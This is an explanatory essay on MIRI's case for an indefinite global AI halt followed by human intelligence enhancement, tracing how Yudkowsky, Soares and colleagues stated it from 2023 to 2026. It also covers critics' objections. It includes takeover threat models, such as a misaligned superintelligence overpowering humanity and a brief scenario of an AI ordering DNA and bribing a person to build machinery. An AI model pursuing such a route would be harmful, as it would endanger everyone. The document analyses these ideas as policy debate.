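# The MIRI case for halting AI until enhanced humans can solve alignment

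## Background: the people, the concepts and the argument in outline

Since 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and several writers close to them have argued that the world should stop trying to build AI more capable than people, and should leave the job of making such AI safe to humans made more intelligent by biotechnology or other means. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, and Soares is its president. Yudkowsky argued for stopping in a 2023 TIME op-ed, and he and Soares did so together in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

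The proposal combines two ideas that people usually discuss separately. The first is an indefinite, worldwide, enforced halt to work towards superintelligence, as opposed to a pause of fixed length. The second is human intelligence enhancement, which means raising cognitive ability through technology such as gene editing.

### Superintelligence and alignment

Superintelligence is AI that is better than the best humans at every mental task. The definition in MIRI's *The Problem*, first published in December 2024 and revised a year later, includes economic, scientific and military ability. The chess program Stockfish easily beats any human player, but it can do nothing except play chess. A superintelligence would have a comparable lead over humans in research, engineering, persuasion and strategy. Kraus (2025) points out in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* that Yudkowsky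 and Soares worry about such future systems, not any that existed when they wrote.

Alignment means giving an AI system goals that lead it to act well by human standards, even when it is more capable than its makers. "Goal" here refers to behaviour and doesn't imply feelings. The chess program Stockfish has the goal of winning in the sense that it steers the game towards a win and finds another route when its opponent blocks the first.

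The last clause of the definition is the hard part. As long as the makers are more capable than the system, they can inspect it, correct it or switch it off, so they lose some time and money if they make a mistake. In *Se eu estiver certo, não haverá sobreviventes* (2026), an interview with the Brazilian magazine Exame, Soares said that today's systems are safe because they would fail if they tried to destroy humanity. MIRI's writers use the term "first critical try" for the first time anyone runs an AI able to overpower humanity, because nobody could correct a failure afterwards.

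MIRI starts from the premise that engineers train modern AI systems rather than design them line by line. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the system's outputs score well, but nobody can tell from the finished numbers what the system will pursue in situations its training did not cover. Developers therefore choose what to reward without choosing the goals that result. MIRI usually compares this to evolution, which selected humans for leaving descendants but gave them a taste for sugar and fat. MIRI also argues that almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and fewer rivals. Humans live on resources that a superintelligence could use, and they might build a second superintelligence to compete with it, so it would have reason to act against them even if it did not hate them. MIRI concludes that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would kill everyone. Its research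 leadership puts the probability of extinction above 90% unless governments step in soon and forcefully.

Many researchers dispute this, either wholly or in degree. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel Prize-winning computer scientist whom MIRI quotes in support of its case, once suggested a 10% chance of extinction within 20 years, and in April 2024 said he thought the risk was above 50%. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* more recently gave his estimate as 10–20%. Jan Leike, who led a team at OpenAI on aligning superintelligence, said in 2023 that the probability was somewhere between 10% and 90%. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, sees "zero chance". Soares puts extinction within a decade above 50%, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Safety Leader Halts Retirement Savings, Fearing Technology Could Wipe Out Humanity* (2026). These figures cover different time spans and assume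 different things about what governments will do, so they can't be compared directly. They are also personal judgements, and even a well-informed person's judgement can change considerably, as Hinton's has.

Kraus's more useful objections concern the reasoning. He notes that AI companies have many engineers who can stop the process, look at the result and try a clever test, while evolution had none. He also distinguishes intelligence from power, since safeguards on computer systems and biology laboratories could limit what even a very capable AI can do. And he finds no clear reason to expect a sharp break between AI weak enough to study safely and AI strong enough to be fatal. If capability grows smoothly, engineers might learn from each generation of systems how to handle the next. These objections make a 90% chance of extinction look hard to defend, but they don't refute the premise, and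 Kraus grants that even a small chance is arguably too high. Everything Yudkowsky and Soares say about enhanced humans depends on that premise, so a reader who rejects it altogether doesn't need their remedy.

### MIRI's changes of course

Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins, as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. By MIRI's own account, its original aim was to speed up progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Yudkowsky assumed at the time that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. According to an independent history, *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, however, the founders wanted safe advanced AI from the start and already saw some of the risks. Yudkowsky soon concluded that a smarter mind need not be kinder, and around 2003 the institute turned to the problem that came to be called alignment a decade later.

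From 2006 to 2012, MIRI mostly tried to build an audience. Yudkowsky's blog posts on reasoning, morality and AI led to LessWrong, the community site where much of the debate about enhancement has since taken place. The institute took its present name in 2013 and spent the following years on mathematical questions about how an artificial agent could reason and make decisions.

In 2017, MIRI's leaders began a more ambitious project because they had come to expect smarter-than-human AI sooner. They hoped to find a way of building AI that did not depend on gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment behind modern training, so that its makers would understand it and could direct it. They kept most of this work private. In December 2020, Soares wrote in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) that the project had "largely failed", in the sense that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope left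 in it to make it their main effort. He did not know why, but thought it might have been poor execution by his team, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the underlying theory. Part of his reason for giving up was that the work was moving too slowly for the time he thought was left. MIRI's leaders also remained pessimistic about most of the proposals they had seen from other people.

This episode matters because the claim that today's researchers cannot solve alignment comes from people who spent years trying and did not succeed. It is weak evidence for that claim, because it concerns one organisation, whose spending peaked at $7.7 million in 2020, and a line of research that outsiders mostly could not read. Soares also left open the possibility that his own team was at fault.

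MIRI scaled back its alignment research from late 2020 and spent the next two years looking for other plans and publishing dialogues with researchers who disagreed. The mood was bleak, and on 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky announced, ostensibly as a joke, a new strategy of "death with dignity", saying that humanity was not going to solve alignment or even try very hard.

Then ChatGPT brought the subject to a wide public, and politicians took warnings of extinction more seriously than MIRI had expected. From 2023 MIRI put policy and communication ahead of research. Harlan Stewart, who took over MIRI's newsletter, attributed the change to less hope that anyone would solve alignment in time and somewhat more hope that governments would agree to stop. MIRI's public description of itself changed a little later. In November 2023, Bourgon's *Written statement* (2023) to a US Senate forum still introduced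 MIRI as a nonprofit that studies the technical challenges of making smarter-than-human AI safe. A year later, MIRI (2024) described its new focus as informing policymakers and the public, and held that an extinction-level catastrophe was extremely likely without an international government effort to suspend frontier AI research. MIRI has kept that focus, and its *Announcing* (2026) lists among a quarter's work an op-ed calling on the US government to lead a global halt.

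### Who makes the argument

Four of the key people work for MIRI. Its *Team* page lists Yudkowsky as co-founder, Soares as president, Malo Bourgon as chief executive and Rob Bensinger under communications. Yudkowsky and Soares supply most of the argument. According to MIRI's *Our Team*, Soares was a software engineer at Google before joining MIRI, where he wrote much of its earlier mathematical agenda. He ran the institute until 2023, when Bourgon took over. Bourgon, an engineer by training, had joined in 2012 and risen to chief operating officer. Bensinger writes and edits for the institute, and helped assemble the online resources that accompany the 2025 book, which contain MIRI's fullest answers to questions about enhancement. Enthusiasm for the idea varies among the staff, and Yudkowsky and Soares are its firm backers.

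Two others are allies rather than employees. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen once did alignment research at MIRI and now works on human intelligence enhancement through the Berkeley Genomics Project. The project promotes reprogenetics, the use of genetic and reproductive technology to let parents make genomic choices for future children, and its June 2025 summit drew over 100 people. He wrote four of the ten articles on the reading list of *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, a MIRI page meant to recruit biologists and funders. GeneSmith is the pen name of a LessWrong writer who has argued since 2023 that gene editing could raise intelligence substantially, first in adults and later in embryos. MIRI's own staff say they are not experts in the biotechnology, and the argument relies on people like these two to judge whether enhancement would work.

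### The IQ scale

Writers on enhancement usually state their targets in IQ points or in standard deviations (SD), the unit for distance from the average. An IQ score is really a rank. The makers of a test give it to a large sample of people, put the results in order, and convert each position into a number so that the scores follow a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. Someone z standard deviations above average has a score of 100 + 15z. About two thirds of people fall within one standard deviation of the average, between 85 and 115, and the curve thins out very quickly beyond that. The bell curve and a world population of 8.3 billion yield these figures:

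| Distance above average | IQ score | Share of people above it | Expected number in the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 SD | 130 | about 1 in 44 | about 190 million |
| 4 SD | 160 | about 1 in 32,000 | about 260,000 |
| 6 SD | 190 | about 1 in 1 billion | about 8 |

Testers can check only the top row by counting. A sample of a few thousand people will probably contain nobody at 4 SD, so the lower rows come from the formula for the curve, and the real numbers could be different. A rank also doesn't measure how much better a person thinks. People at 6 SD are far rarer than people at 4 SD, but nobody knows how large a difference in research ability that represents. Past 6 SD, the scale loses its ordinary meaning. The formula predicts one person above 7 SD in roughly 780 billion, several times the number of people ever born, so a score that high has to be an extrapolation rather than a rank among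 real people.

### The argument in numbered form

MIRI's *Why would making humans smarter help?*, part of the online resources for the book, contains most of the argument in a few pages. Laid out as premises it goes like this:

1. Unaligned superintelligence is fatal. Whoever builds it, and for whatever purpose, everyone dies.
2. Present researchers cannot reliably align it. The problem is probably soluble, but they would have to get it right on the first critical try, and they are not good enough at telling a real solution from one that only looks right.
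3. AI cannot be trusted to do the work for them. An AI clever enough to solve the problem would already be dangerous, and the researchers would have no way to check its answer.
4. Enhanced humans might succeed, and they would keep human motives, because their brains and emotions would be essentially like those of everyone else.
5. Enhancement cannot win a race against AI. Even enhanced researchers would need years or decades for the problem, and unrestrained AI development would not leave them that long.

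So the halt has to come first, then enhancement, and only then an attempt at aligned superintelligence.

MIRI's confidence drops sharply from the top of this list to the bottom. Its leaders are close to certain that unaligned superintelligence is fatal. They think enhancement is the most promising of several paths worth trying, but they say only that it might work and that it remains "very uncertain" whether the plan would succeed.

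The demand for a halt does not depend on enhancement. It rests only on the claims that AI is dangerous and that no human or machine can be relied on to remove the danger, and MIRI explicitly invites people who dislike the idea of enhancing humans to support a halt anyway. Enhancement adds a way to end the halt. Without it, MIRI thinks alignment could easily take several generations of researchers, and a halt that long would have to outlast many governments.

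Critics who accept the danger tend to challenge the third premise. Kraus calls the use of AI systems to speed up alignment research perhaps the most important reason for optimism. If it works, there is much less reason for either the halt or the enhancement programme. Benson-Tilsen mostly agrees with the long-term aim but questions whether the halt must come first. He has written that ten geniuses in a basement could at least in principle solve a technical problem, while stopping AI research means persuading "myriads of people". He thinks it quite possible that no slowdown will succeed and that AI will still prove hard to build. In that case, enhanced researchers would be urgently useful even without a halt.

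## What was proposed, and how its details changed from 2023 to 2026

At the end of March 2023, Yudkowsky called for a halt to AI in a magazine article, and the next day he told an interviewer how he thought people should use the time. Over the following two and a half years, he, Soares and their colleagues at MIRI returned to the proposal repeatedly, usually in a few lines of a footnote, a podcast or a reply to a stranger's question. The details differ between statements, sometimes because the speakers had changed their minds and sometimes only because they were talking to a different audience.

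### The TIME op-ed

TIME published Yudkowsky's op-ed on 29 March 2023. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of new technology, had just published an open letter calling on laboratories to pause their largest training runs for six months. Yudkowsky thought this far too short. Researchers had needed more than 60 years to get from the first ideas about AI to the systems of 2023, and he thought making superhuman AI safe, meaning only that it would not kill literally everyone, could reasonably take at least half that long. He asked for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries.

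Yudkowsky's TIME article did not mention enhanced humans. Its only hint of the idea was that, if he had infinite freedom to write laws, he might allow a single exception for AI trained solely to solve problems in biology and biotechnology. Developers could not train it on text from the internet or take it as far as "talking or planning". He added that he would drop the exception immediately and shut everything down if it was "remotely complicating the issue".

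He did not explain what the exception was for, and a reader could easily have taken it for a concession to medicine.

### The Patel interview

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel recorded an interview with Yudkowsky the next day. He asked what would happen if a moratorium took hold, and whether there was a plan for solving alignment by waiting a few years. Yudkowsky answered that a few years would not be enough, and that he hoped human intelligence enhancement would work. He said this was why he had mentioned an exception for biology.

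He said that a sane planet would "shut it all down and work on human intelligence enhancement". He thought that making people smarter had a chance of going right, while making an extremely smart AI had no realistic chance at that point. He did not expect Earth to take this course, and said, "I think we are all going to die." He also doubted that there would be enough time for genetically engineered people, though he added a "maybe".

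Patel then asked how many of the futures in which humanity survives involve enhanced humans. Yudkowsky gave no figure. He described enhancement as one "Hail Mary pass" among several, after the desperate long throw at the end of an American football game, and went on to list others:

- **Neurofeedback.** Researchers could put people in brain scanners and train them to rationalise less. A small light might come on, for example, whenever someone was reasoning backwards from a conclusion they wanted to be true.
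- **Chatbots that spread sanity.** Developers could take systems at the level of GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that month, and use human feedback to make them consistently smart, nice and charitable in conversation. They could then release a billion of them on Twitter. Yudkowsky worried that this would not be the most profitable use of the technology.
- **Uploading.** Scientists could slice and scan a brain, run it as a simulation, and then improve the simulation or speed it up. He thought this quite dangerous, but without "the utter lethality of artificial intelligence".

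Yudkowsky was improvising, and he reminded Patel that Patel had asked for long shots. Still, his list shows that he thought people needed help to stop fooling themselves. Neurofeedback and friendly chatbots would give people of ordinary ability that help, though they wouldn't make anyone cleverer than the best living scientists. Helping people stop fooling themselves remained central to his case for enhancement in later years.

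### The biology exemption

The exemption fits the rest of the proposal because enhancement depends on biology, which AI might speed up. A program trained on genomes or protein structures could help people develop gene editing, yet its training data would contain nothing about human beings, computers or politics. The limits in the op-ed fit Yudkowsky's wider argument, since an AI would have trouble persuading anyone if it could not talk, or pursuing a goal against opposition if it could not plan. General-purpose chatbots would not be exempt, however useful to biologists, because their developers train them on internet text.

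Yudkowsky did not say what complication he feared, but an exemption for biology would make a treaty harder to verify. If a treaty only limits the computing power used for training, inspectors need to know how many chips a data centre has and how heavily they are used. If it exempts biology, inspectors also need to know what data a system was trained on and what the finished system can do. A government could cheat by describing its project as medical research. The exemption would therefore make enhancement faster but the halt easier to evade, and Yudkowsky gave the halt priority.

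In the online resources for the 2025 book, MIRI still hoped that AI could help with human enhancement, but did not ask for such AI to be exempt from the halt. It said that "carefully targeted biotech-focused AI" might speed up work on enhancement, and that "dumber-than-human AIs" might one day make possible medical technology that raises people's intelligence well past Einstein's. These phrases are less precise than Yudkowsky's 2023 op-ed, which drew the line by training data and by specific abilities such as talking. "Dumber than human" is a judgement about overall ability that regulators would have to turn into a test.

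### "Back off and augment"

Around the end of 2023, Yudkowsky gave the proposal its shortest and firmest wording in a comment on another researcher's post, *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky*. The post goes through a list of objections that Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, had made to Yudkowsky's views. It divides the field into "Prosers", who expect AI to improve gradually and fairly predictably, and "Poets", who put more hope in theory, and counts Yudkowsky as a Poet.

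He rejected the name and denied thinking that anyone could solve alignment on paper. Experiments on systems too weak to be dangerous would not solve it either, he wrote, because there was no good reason to expect their behaviour to carry over to dangerous ones. He called even a combination of theory and safe, small experiments "impossibly hard" for people as they are. His message to humanity was therefore "back off and augment", not "back off and solve it with a clever theory".

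Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher who had worked with MIRI for years, asked how augmented people would solve alignment. Yudkowsky replied that they could do it however they liked, once they were "past the point of expecting things to work that sometimes don't work". He declined to share his own guesses, because "any group that still needs my hints should wait and augment harder".

This is a much stronger claim than he had made to Patel. He had presented enhancement as one long shot among several, and now he made it a condition of going ahead. A halt that only gave today's theorists more time would not satisfy him, even though theory had been MIRI's main focus from 2013 until 2017.

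The comment also contains something like a stopping rule. Yudkowsky wanted researchers to be right whenever they expected to be right, and he did not name an IQ they had to reach. But a group that overrates its own ideas will probably overrate its judgement too, and so conclude too early that it has met this standard. Someone outside the group would have to check, perhaps by recording its predictions in other hard and unfamiliar fields and counting how many came true. Yudkowsky did not discuss how to do this.

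Some readers disliked the refusal to give hints. One pointed out that many twentieth-century physicists could never have derived quantum mechanics or general relativity alone, but did useful work once others had laid the foundations. Another reader thought "back off" alone would be a better public message because it was easier to understand and didn't sound like a science-fiction disaster film. MIRI's official statements over the next two years came closer to this advice than to Yudkowsky's slogan.

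### MIRI's strategy in 2024

Malo Bourgon's *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, published on 5 January 2024, made an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI the institute's first objective. Bourgon wrote that the halt should last until humanity's knowledge, and its justified confidence in that knowledge, had "drastically changed", and until people could keep such systems out of the hands of malicious or careless actors. Bourgon did not mention enhanced humans in these conditions.

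Enhancement appeared in a footnote, which begins with the statement that MIRI would consider it an enormous tragedy if humanity never developed superintelligence. The halt was therefore never meant to be permanent, but regulators might find it hard to tell when it was safe to resume. Bourgon reported that, to avoid this problem, Soares suggested researchers stop trying to build general AI from scratch and work instead on emulating human brains or enhancing human cognition. The risks would be far lower, and officials would find it much easier to recognise success.

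Bourgon added that people at MIRI had "different levels of hope" about enhancement, but that Soares and Yudkowsky both believed humanity should not attempt alignment at its current level of ability. They wanted humanity to pursue enhancement first, "e.g., via uploading", and leave alignment to the smarter humans who resulted.

Soares's point about regulators is new and only half convincing. Officials could see for themselves whether an enhanced person solved harder problems than anyone had before, but it would be as hard as ever for them to judge that person's claim to have solved alignment. Even if enhancement gave them better experts to trust, at some point they would have to let somebody build a superintelligence based on an argument they could not follow.

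The same update reports a poll from autumn 2023 in which most of MIRI's researchers estimated when general AI would arrive. The median estimate was 9 years away and the mean 14.6, with one outlier at 52. If those estimates were right, no slow method of enhancement could finish first unless someone held AI back.

People who followed the debate closely already knew the idea of combining a halt with enhancement. Yudkowsky had asked on a prediction market how things might turn out well, and in early January 2024 the leading answer was that humanity would coordinate for long enough to develop "human intelligence augmentation, uploading, or some other pathway" out of its period of danger. The traders were ranking ways of surviving, so their choice is evidence that the idea was popular among them, but it doesn't show that they thought it likely to happen.

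On 29 May 2024, MIRI published a communications strategy for its new course. The objective was to persuade the major powers to shut down the development of frontier AI worldwide (MIRI, 2024). A reader on LessWrong asked what the extra time would be for, and proposed calling the unknown process X and comparing its speed with the speed of AI. If X needs 40 years and dangerous AI is 10 years away, a factor of four has to be made up by speeding up X, slowing down AI, or both. Nobody could judge which would be easier without knowing what X was.

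Gretta Duleba, whose job was to run and expand the communications team, according to Howe's *MIRI Communications Team 2024 Recap*, gave an answer. She wrote that if humanity got "a little more time rather than a lot more time", one hope was that various forms of cognitive enhancement might start to work, and that smarter humans would then make faster progress on alignment. She did not say what a lot more time would be for, but the natural reading is that it might let people solve the problem without enhancement.

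This is milder than "back off and augment". Yudkowsky had presented enhancement as necessary, while Duleba presented it as a way to shorten the wait. Their colleague Harlan Stewart was vaguer still, writing in MIRI's newsletter that the brakes should stay on "long enough for the world to find some realistic path forward". The three don't contradict each other outright, but each would have given a different answer in 2024 about what had to happen before the halt could end.

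### The Trajectory interview and the thousand years

Yudkowsky had mentioned enhancement only in passing in the Patel interview, but in January 2025 he discussed it at length with Daniel Faggella on The Trajectory, a podcast about what sort of intelligence should come after humanity. The episode, *Human Augmentation as a Safer AGI Pathway*, came out on 24 January and is part of a series on how to govern artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with the full range of human abilities.

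All Israel News' *Prominent transhumanist on Artificial General Intelligence* quotes a January interview in which Yudkowsky described what enhanced humans might do. The article does not identify the interview or give its year. It is very probably Faggella's, because Yudkowsky speaks in it of "worthy successors", which is the guiding phrase of Faggella's podcast. He said that "intelligence-augmented humans" could potentially develop AGI safely, and sketched the steps:

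1. The enhanced humans probably build what he called "a super engineer".
2. They may use it to upload themselves into computers.
3. As uploads they "keep on working for this for another thousand years", while the world outside does not burn down in the meantime.
4. Because they run so fast, only "a day or three days" go by outside before they bring out a superintelligence that really is supposed to be nice.

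To fit a thousand years into three days, the uploads would have to think some 120,000 times faster than a biological brain. To fit them into one day, they would have to think about 365,000 times faster. Even at the lower speed, an upload would live through about 80 days in the minute it took someone outside to read a progress report. Nobody could supervise the work as it happened, so the people outside would have to choose whom to upload and then accept the results.

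The order had also changed. When Yudkowsky spoke to Patel, he presented uploading as an alternative in case genetic engineering took too long. Now uploading came second, after some other kind of enhancement had produced people capable of managing it. This addresses one problem, which is that scanning and simulating a human brain is beyond present science. Smarter scientists might do it sooner.

Yudkowsky's term "super engineer" suggests a machine with superhuman engineering ability, which by his own reasoning could be dangerous. If it is, the enhanced humans would have to make it safe before uploading gave them their thousand years, and the first critical try might come at the first step instead of the last. A machine narrow enough to be harmless would avoid this problem, but it would still have to be good enough to invent uploading.

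Two months later, at the SXSW festival in Texas, Yudkowsky spoke on a panel about how to stop AGI from killing everyone. According to All Israel News, he said that "we must stop everything" and that nobody was close to being able to design a polite, obedient superintelligence aligned with what people intend.

### The book and its website

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* went on sale on 16 September 2025, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*. The book's online resources include an answer to the question of why smarter humans would help. In that answer, MIRI specified more precisely than before how much enhancement it wanted, but claimed a smaller role for enhancement in its overall plan.

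The target is people "one or two steps beyond" researchers such as Albert Einstein and the mathematician John von Neumann, though MIRI did not define a step. Using the terms of Yudkowsky's earlier comment on Prosers and Poets, it said such people might reach the point where they succeed whenever they expect to. It made this standard more plausible by adding that they could still make plenty of mistakes, as long as they were not systematically overconfident or underconfident in difficult new areas. For example, a person whose "70% likely" predictions come true seven times in ten meets this description, despite often being wrong.

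MIRI wrote of "a crack team of genetically engineered supergeniuses", but also of "a large number of upgraded researchers". It wanted enhancement to go slowly, with people who were visibly altruistic from the start. Uploading does not come up. MIRI stressed that the researchers would only need to become clever enough to work out how to build a vast superintelligence, not become one themselves.

MIRI's answer is firmest about timing. MIRI thought the researchers might need "years or decades", so enhancement would come too late to save anyone if a breakthrough in AI came as early as 2028 or 2032. It refused to treat speeding up enhancement as a substitute for slowing down AI. Faster enhancement would shorten the time that AI had to be completely halted, but MIRI thinks no achievable speed will be enough if AI development continues.

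MIRI called enhancement "just one of many examples" of what humanity could invest in after a shutdown. It considered enhancement the most promising example at the time but advised against relying on a single approach. In January 2024 Bourgon had described support for enhancement as the opinion of two colleagues. Less than two years later, MIRI was helping to recruit for it by asking biologists, funders and policymakers to get in touch.

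The halt was still MIRI's main demand in public in 2026.

### The statements compared

The table sets the seven statements side by side. A dash means that the passage discussed above leaves the point open.

| Statement | Method | How much enhancement | AI for biology | Time | Confidence | Plan or option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIME op-ed, 29 March 2023 | — | — | Possible legal exception, which Yudkowsky would give up | Indefinite halt; safety could take 30 years or more | Everyone dies if AI work goes ahead | — |
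| Patel interview, recorded the next day | Genetic engineering, neurofeedback, uploading | "Smarter" or "a little saner" | Exception meant to help enhancement | More than a few years | Has "a chance of going right" | What a sane planet would do, but one long shot among several |
| Yudkowsky's comment, around the end of 2023 | — | Until people no longer expect failures to succeed | — | Wait until they qualify | — | The plan |
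| Bourgon's footnote, January 2024 | Uploading, as an example | "Smarter (trans)humans" | — | Until knowledge and confidence have changed drastically | Varies among the staff | The plan of Soares and Yudkowsky |
| Duleba's reply, 2024 | "Various forms" | Smarter | — | "A little more time" | A hope | An option |
| The Trajectory interview, January 2025 | Enhancement, then perhaps uploading | Enough to develop AGI safely | — | A thousand years for the uploads, days for everyone else | Could potentially work | The route to safe AGI |
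| MIRI's book website, September 2025 | Biotechnology, including genetic engineering | One or two steps beyond Einstein or von Neumann | A possible help | Years or decades | "Very uncertain" | The most promising of several options |

### Yudkowsky's view before 2023

Yudkowsky used to see human enhancement mainly as harder than building AI. In his 2008 book chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, he compared upgrading a human brain to enlarging a living bird in stages, without killing it, until it was as big and as fast as a Boeing 747. He did not call this impossible, but he thought AI would probably come first and could then help to bring about radical enhancement.

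Yudkowsky's position has changed less than the contrast with "back off and augment" suggests. In the 2008 chapter he judged AI easier to achieve than enhanced human intelligence, and he has not reversed that judgement. MIRI's insistence in 2025 that enhancement cannot win a race against AI rests on it too. In 2008 he treated AI's advantage as a reason to work on making AI friendly, but since 2023 he has treated it as a reason to hold AI back. The 2025 proposal also asks for people only somewhat beyond the best scientists in history, a much smaller enhancement than the chapter's analogy of a bird scaled up to the size of an airliner.

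His view of a halt changed far more. In September 2021, in a written discussion with other researchers, he said he had invented a fictional world so well coordinated that it stopped all progress in its computing industry, but that Earth "was never going to go down that route". He thought that at any plausible level of coordination, humanity had a technical problem. In April 2022 he told someone who hoped for a political solution to try first to ban gain-of-function research, meaning experiments that make viruses more dangerous. He said they would learn something if they succeeded at that easier task and lose a dangerous optimism if they failed. In his "death with dignity" post that month, which Lawfare quotes, he called survival "unattainable".

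### Changes of mind and changes of emphasis

Yudkowsky has explained why he came to think a halt was worth asking for, though he did not become confident that governments would agree to one. He told Patel that he had thought their agreement very unlikely and had assumed that the idea had no popular support. His friends then reported that people outside the technology industry, when told of the danger, tended to say that perhaps nobody should build such a thing. Bourgon gave a similar account for MIRI as a whole. When a reader later reminded Yudkowsky of what he had said in 2022, he answered that he was still no great optimist about policy: "There is just nothing else left."

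Views on biotechnology also seem to have become more hopeful. In 2023 Yudkowsky doubted that genetically engineered humans would arrive in time. By 2025 MIRI considered enhancement a real possibility, after speaking to a number of biotechnology researchers who saw promising near-term approaches. The two judgements are not fully comparable, though, because Yudkowsky was guessing how much time the world would actually have, while MIRI was asking what people could do if the world stopped AI first. Researchers also tend to be optimistic about their own fields, so their encouragement is a modest reason for greater confidence.

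It is harder to say why the website leaves out uploading. Yudkowsky was still talking about it in January 2025, eight months before the book, so he had probably not given up on it. The website's case for trusting enhanced humans depends on their having essentially the same brains and emotions as everyone else. That is easier to claim for people who are "modestly smarter" than for simulations that live through a thousand years in a weekend. MIRI may have left uploading out because it fits this argument badly, or because general readers would find it outlandish. Either way, newcomers who read the website's milder version learn less than Faggella's listeners did about how far Yudkowsky thinks enhancement might go.

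Enhancement went from "the plan" to "one of many examples" mostly because the audience changed. Yudkowsky wrote "back off and augment" on a specialist forum for fellow researchers, many of whom already thought enhancement desirable. The book was for everyone, including people who find the idea repugnant but would support a halt. One such person is the evangelical Christian who wrote an All Israel News article welcoming Yudkowsky's call to stop but rejecting his hope "to be a posthuman someday". A campaign that demanded enhancement as well as a halt would lose his support. According to Astral Codex Ten, MIRI believes the public is tired of cautious messages and ready for a blunt one. But MIRI was blunt only about the halt and left people free to disagree about enhancement.

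## Why they think today's researchers cannot solve alignment

On the website for the 2025 book, MIRI wrote that alignment doesn't look fundamentally impossible, but that humans are nowhere close to solving it. It also wrote that, because humans are not intelligent enough, a researcher's belief that they have a solution is not strong evidence that they have one. This second claim matters more to the case for enhancement.

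MIRI thinks today's researchers can't recognise a solution to alignment when they see one, so more time won't help them. If they were only a long way from a solution, they might reach it with more time, money and colleagues. MIRI expects that sooner or later one of them will propose a method that doesn't work, enough others will believe in it, and somebody will rely on it to build a superintelligent AI.

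The book is less exact about where the fault lies. In a passage that Kraus quotes, Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that the challenge is "not surmountable with anything like humanity's current level of knowledge and skill". Knowledge and skill can grow without any change to the brain, so someone who read only this sentence might think a long halt would be enough. On its website, MIRI blames humans "as a class" for not being savvy, careful and self-aware enough. It also warns against assuming that people as they are must be able to solve the problem. Some problems may be too hard for the best scientists alive to solve at all, or to solve in time.

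### The first critical try

Researchers in most fields don't have to be right in advance. They try something, it fails, they find out why and they try again. MIRI accepts that humanity has gained much of its knowledge this way, and that people can usually afford to be naive because one scientist's mistake doesn't kill everyone. Its argument about the first critical try is that this method breaks down at one particular point:

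1. Researchers can test alignment methods on AI that is too weak to overpower humanity, and they survive when a method fails.
2. At some point somebody runs an AI that is strong enough to overpower humanity.
3. If that AI has the wrong goals, it acts on them, and the people who would have corrected the mistake are dead or powerless.
4. Nobody can learn from that failure, so the method has to work the first time anyone uses it on an AI that strong.
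5. Success therefore depends on people who can tell in advance whether a method will work.

In *AGI Ruin*, his 2022 list of reasons to expect disaster, Yudkowsky gave an example of how the third step might happen. An AI with internet access emails DNA sequences to companies that make proteins to order. It then bribes or persuades someone who doesn't know they are dealing with an AI to mix the proteins in a beaker. The mixture forms a tiny factory, which builds more advanced machinery. Yudkowsky called this a lower bound, since a real superintelligence might find something better. Kraus doubts that inventing such factories would be easy, especially for an AI only moderately more capable than people. But the argument depends little on the details, since any route that humans fail to block would be enough.

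The book compares alignment with three kinds of engineering in which mistakes have severe consequences. Engineers often discover a defect in a space probe only after launch, when they can't reach it. In a nuclear reactor, a chain reaction can grow faster than the operators can respond. In computer security, a defence has to withstand an intelligent opponent who looks for any case its designers missed. Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence would combine all three difficulties, with the AI itself as the opponent. Kraus replies that analogies can mislead, especially for a technology with no clear precedent. The comparisons show that engineers sometimes can't try again after a failure, but they can't show how hard alignment is, because unenhanced people build working probes and reactors.

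### Alchemists and Einstein

MIRI uses the history of alchemy to explain why a researcher's confidence is weak evidence that they are right. Alchemists believed they were close to turning lead into gold, which nuclear physicists can now do by knocking particles out of lead atoms. MIRI thinks that knowing how to do this should feel very different from having an alchemist's false insight, and that a sufficiently careful mind could notice the difference. But the alchemists kept mistaking false insights for real knowledge, even though their experiments never produced any gold.

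Modern scientists do better, but MIRI thinks they have the same weakness. They grow attached to their theories and give them up only after the evidence has gone against them repeatedly. MIRI cites the old joke that science advances one funeral at a time, meaning that some scientists never change their minds.

MIRI contrasts Einstein with the alchemists. Einstein worked out general relativity, his theory of gravity, mostly by thinking hard about a small amount of evidence. He finished it in 1915, decades before engineers put clocks into orbit and saw them run at a different rate from clocks on the ground. MIRI concludes that it is possible for a person to find the right answer before the evidence becomes overwhelming. Few of even the best scientists can do this, but MIRI hopes that people somewhat more capable than Einstein could do it reliably.

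The comparison with alchemy is at least as good an argument for better methods as for better brains. The chemists who replaced the alchemists had the same kind of brains, but they weighed their materials carefully and described their procedures openly, so that others could repeat them and find the mistakes. MIRI can answer that these methods depend on repeated experiments, and nobody can repeat an experiment that kills everyone. That answer is good for the first critical try but weaker for the years before it, when alignment researchers can measure, publish and repeat experiments as much as chemists do.

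### An example with invented error rates

A researcher's confidence in an alignment proposal could mean very little, as an example with invented numbers, not MIRI's, illustrates. Suppose that 1 proposal in 100 is sound, meaning that it would work on a superintelligence. Suppose also that a capable researcher studies each proposal and is convinced by 90% of the sound ones, but also by 20% of the unsound ones.

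Out of 10,000 proposals, 100 are sound and 9,900 are not. The researcher believes in 90 of the sound ones and 1,980 of the unsound ones. So a proposal that convinces this researcher is sound in only 90 cases out of 2,070, or about 4% of the time. In general, if *p* is the share of proposals that are sound, *a* the share of sound ones that convince and *b* the share of unsound ones that convince, the chance that a convincing proposal is sound is

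*pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*).

The table shows what happens when one of the three numbers changes.

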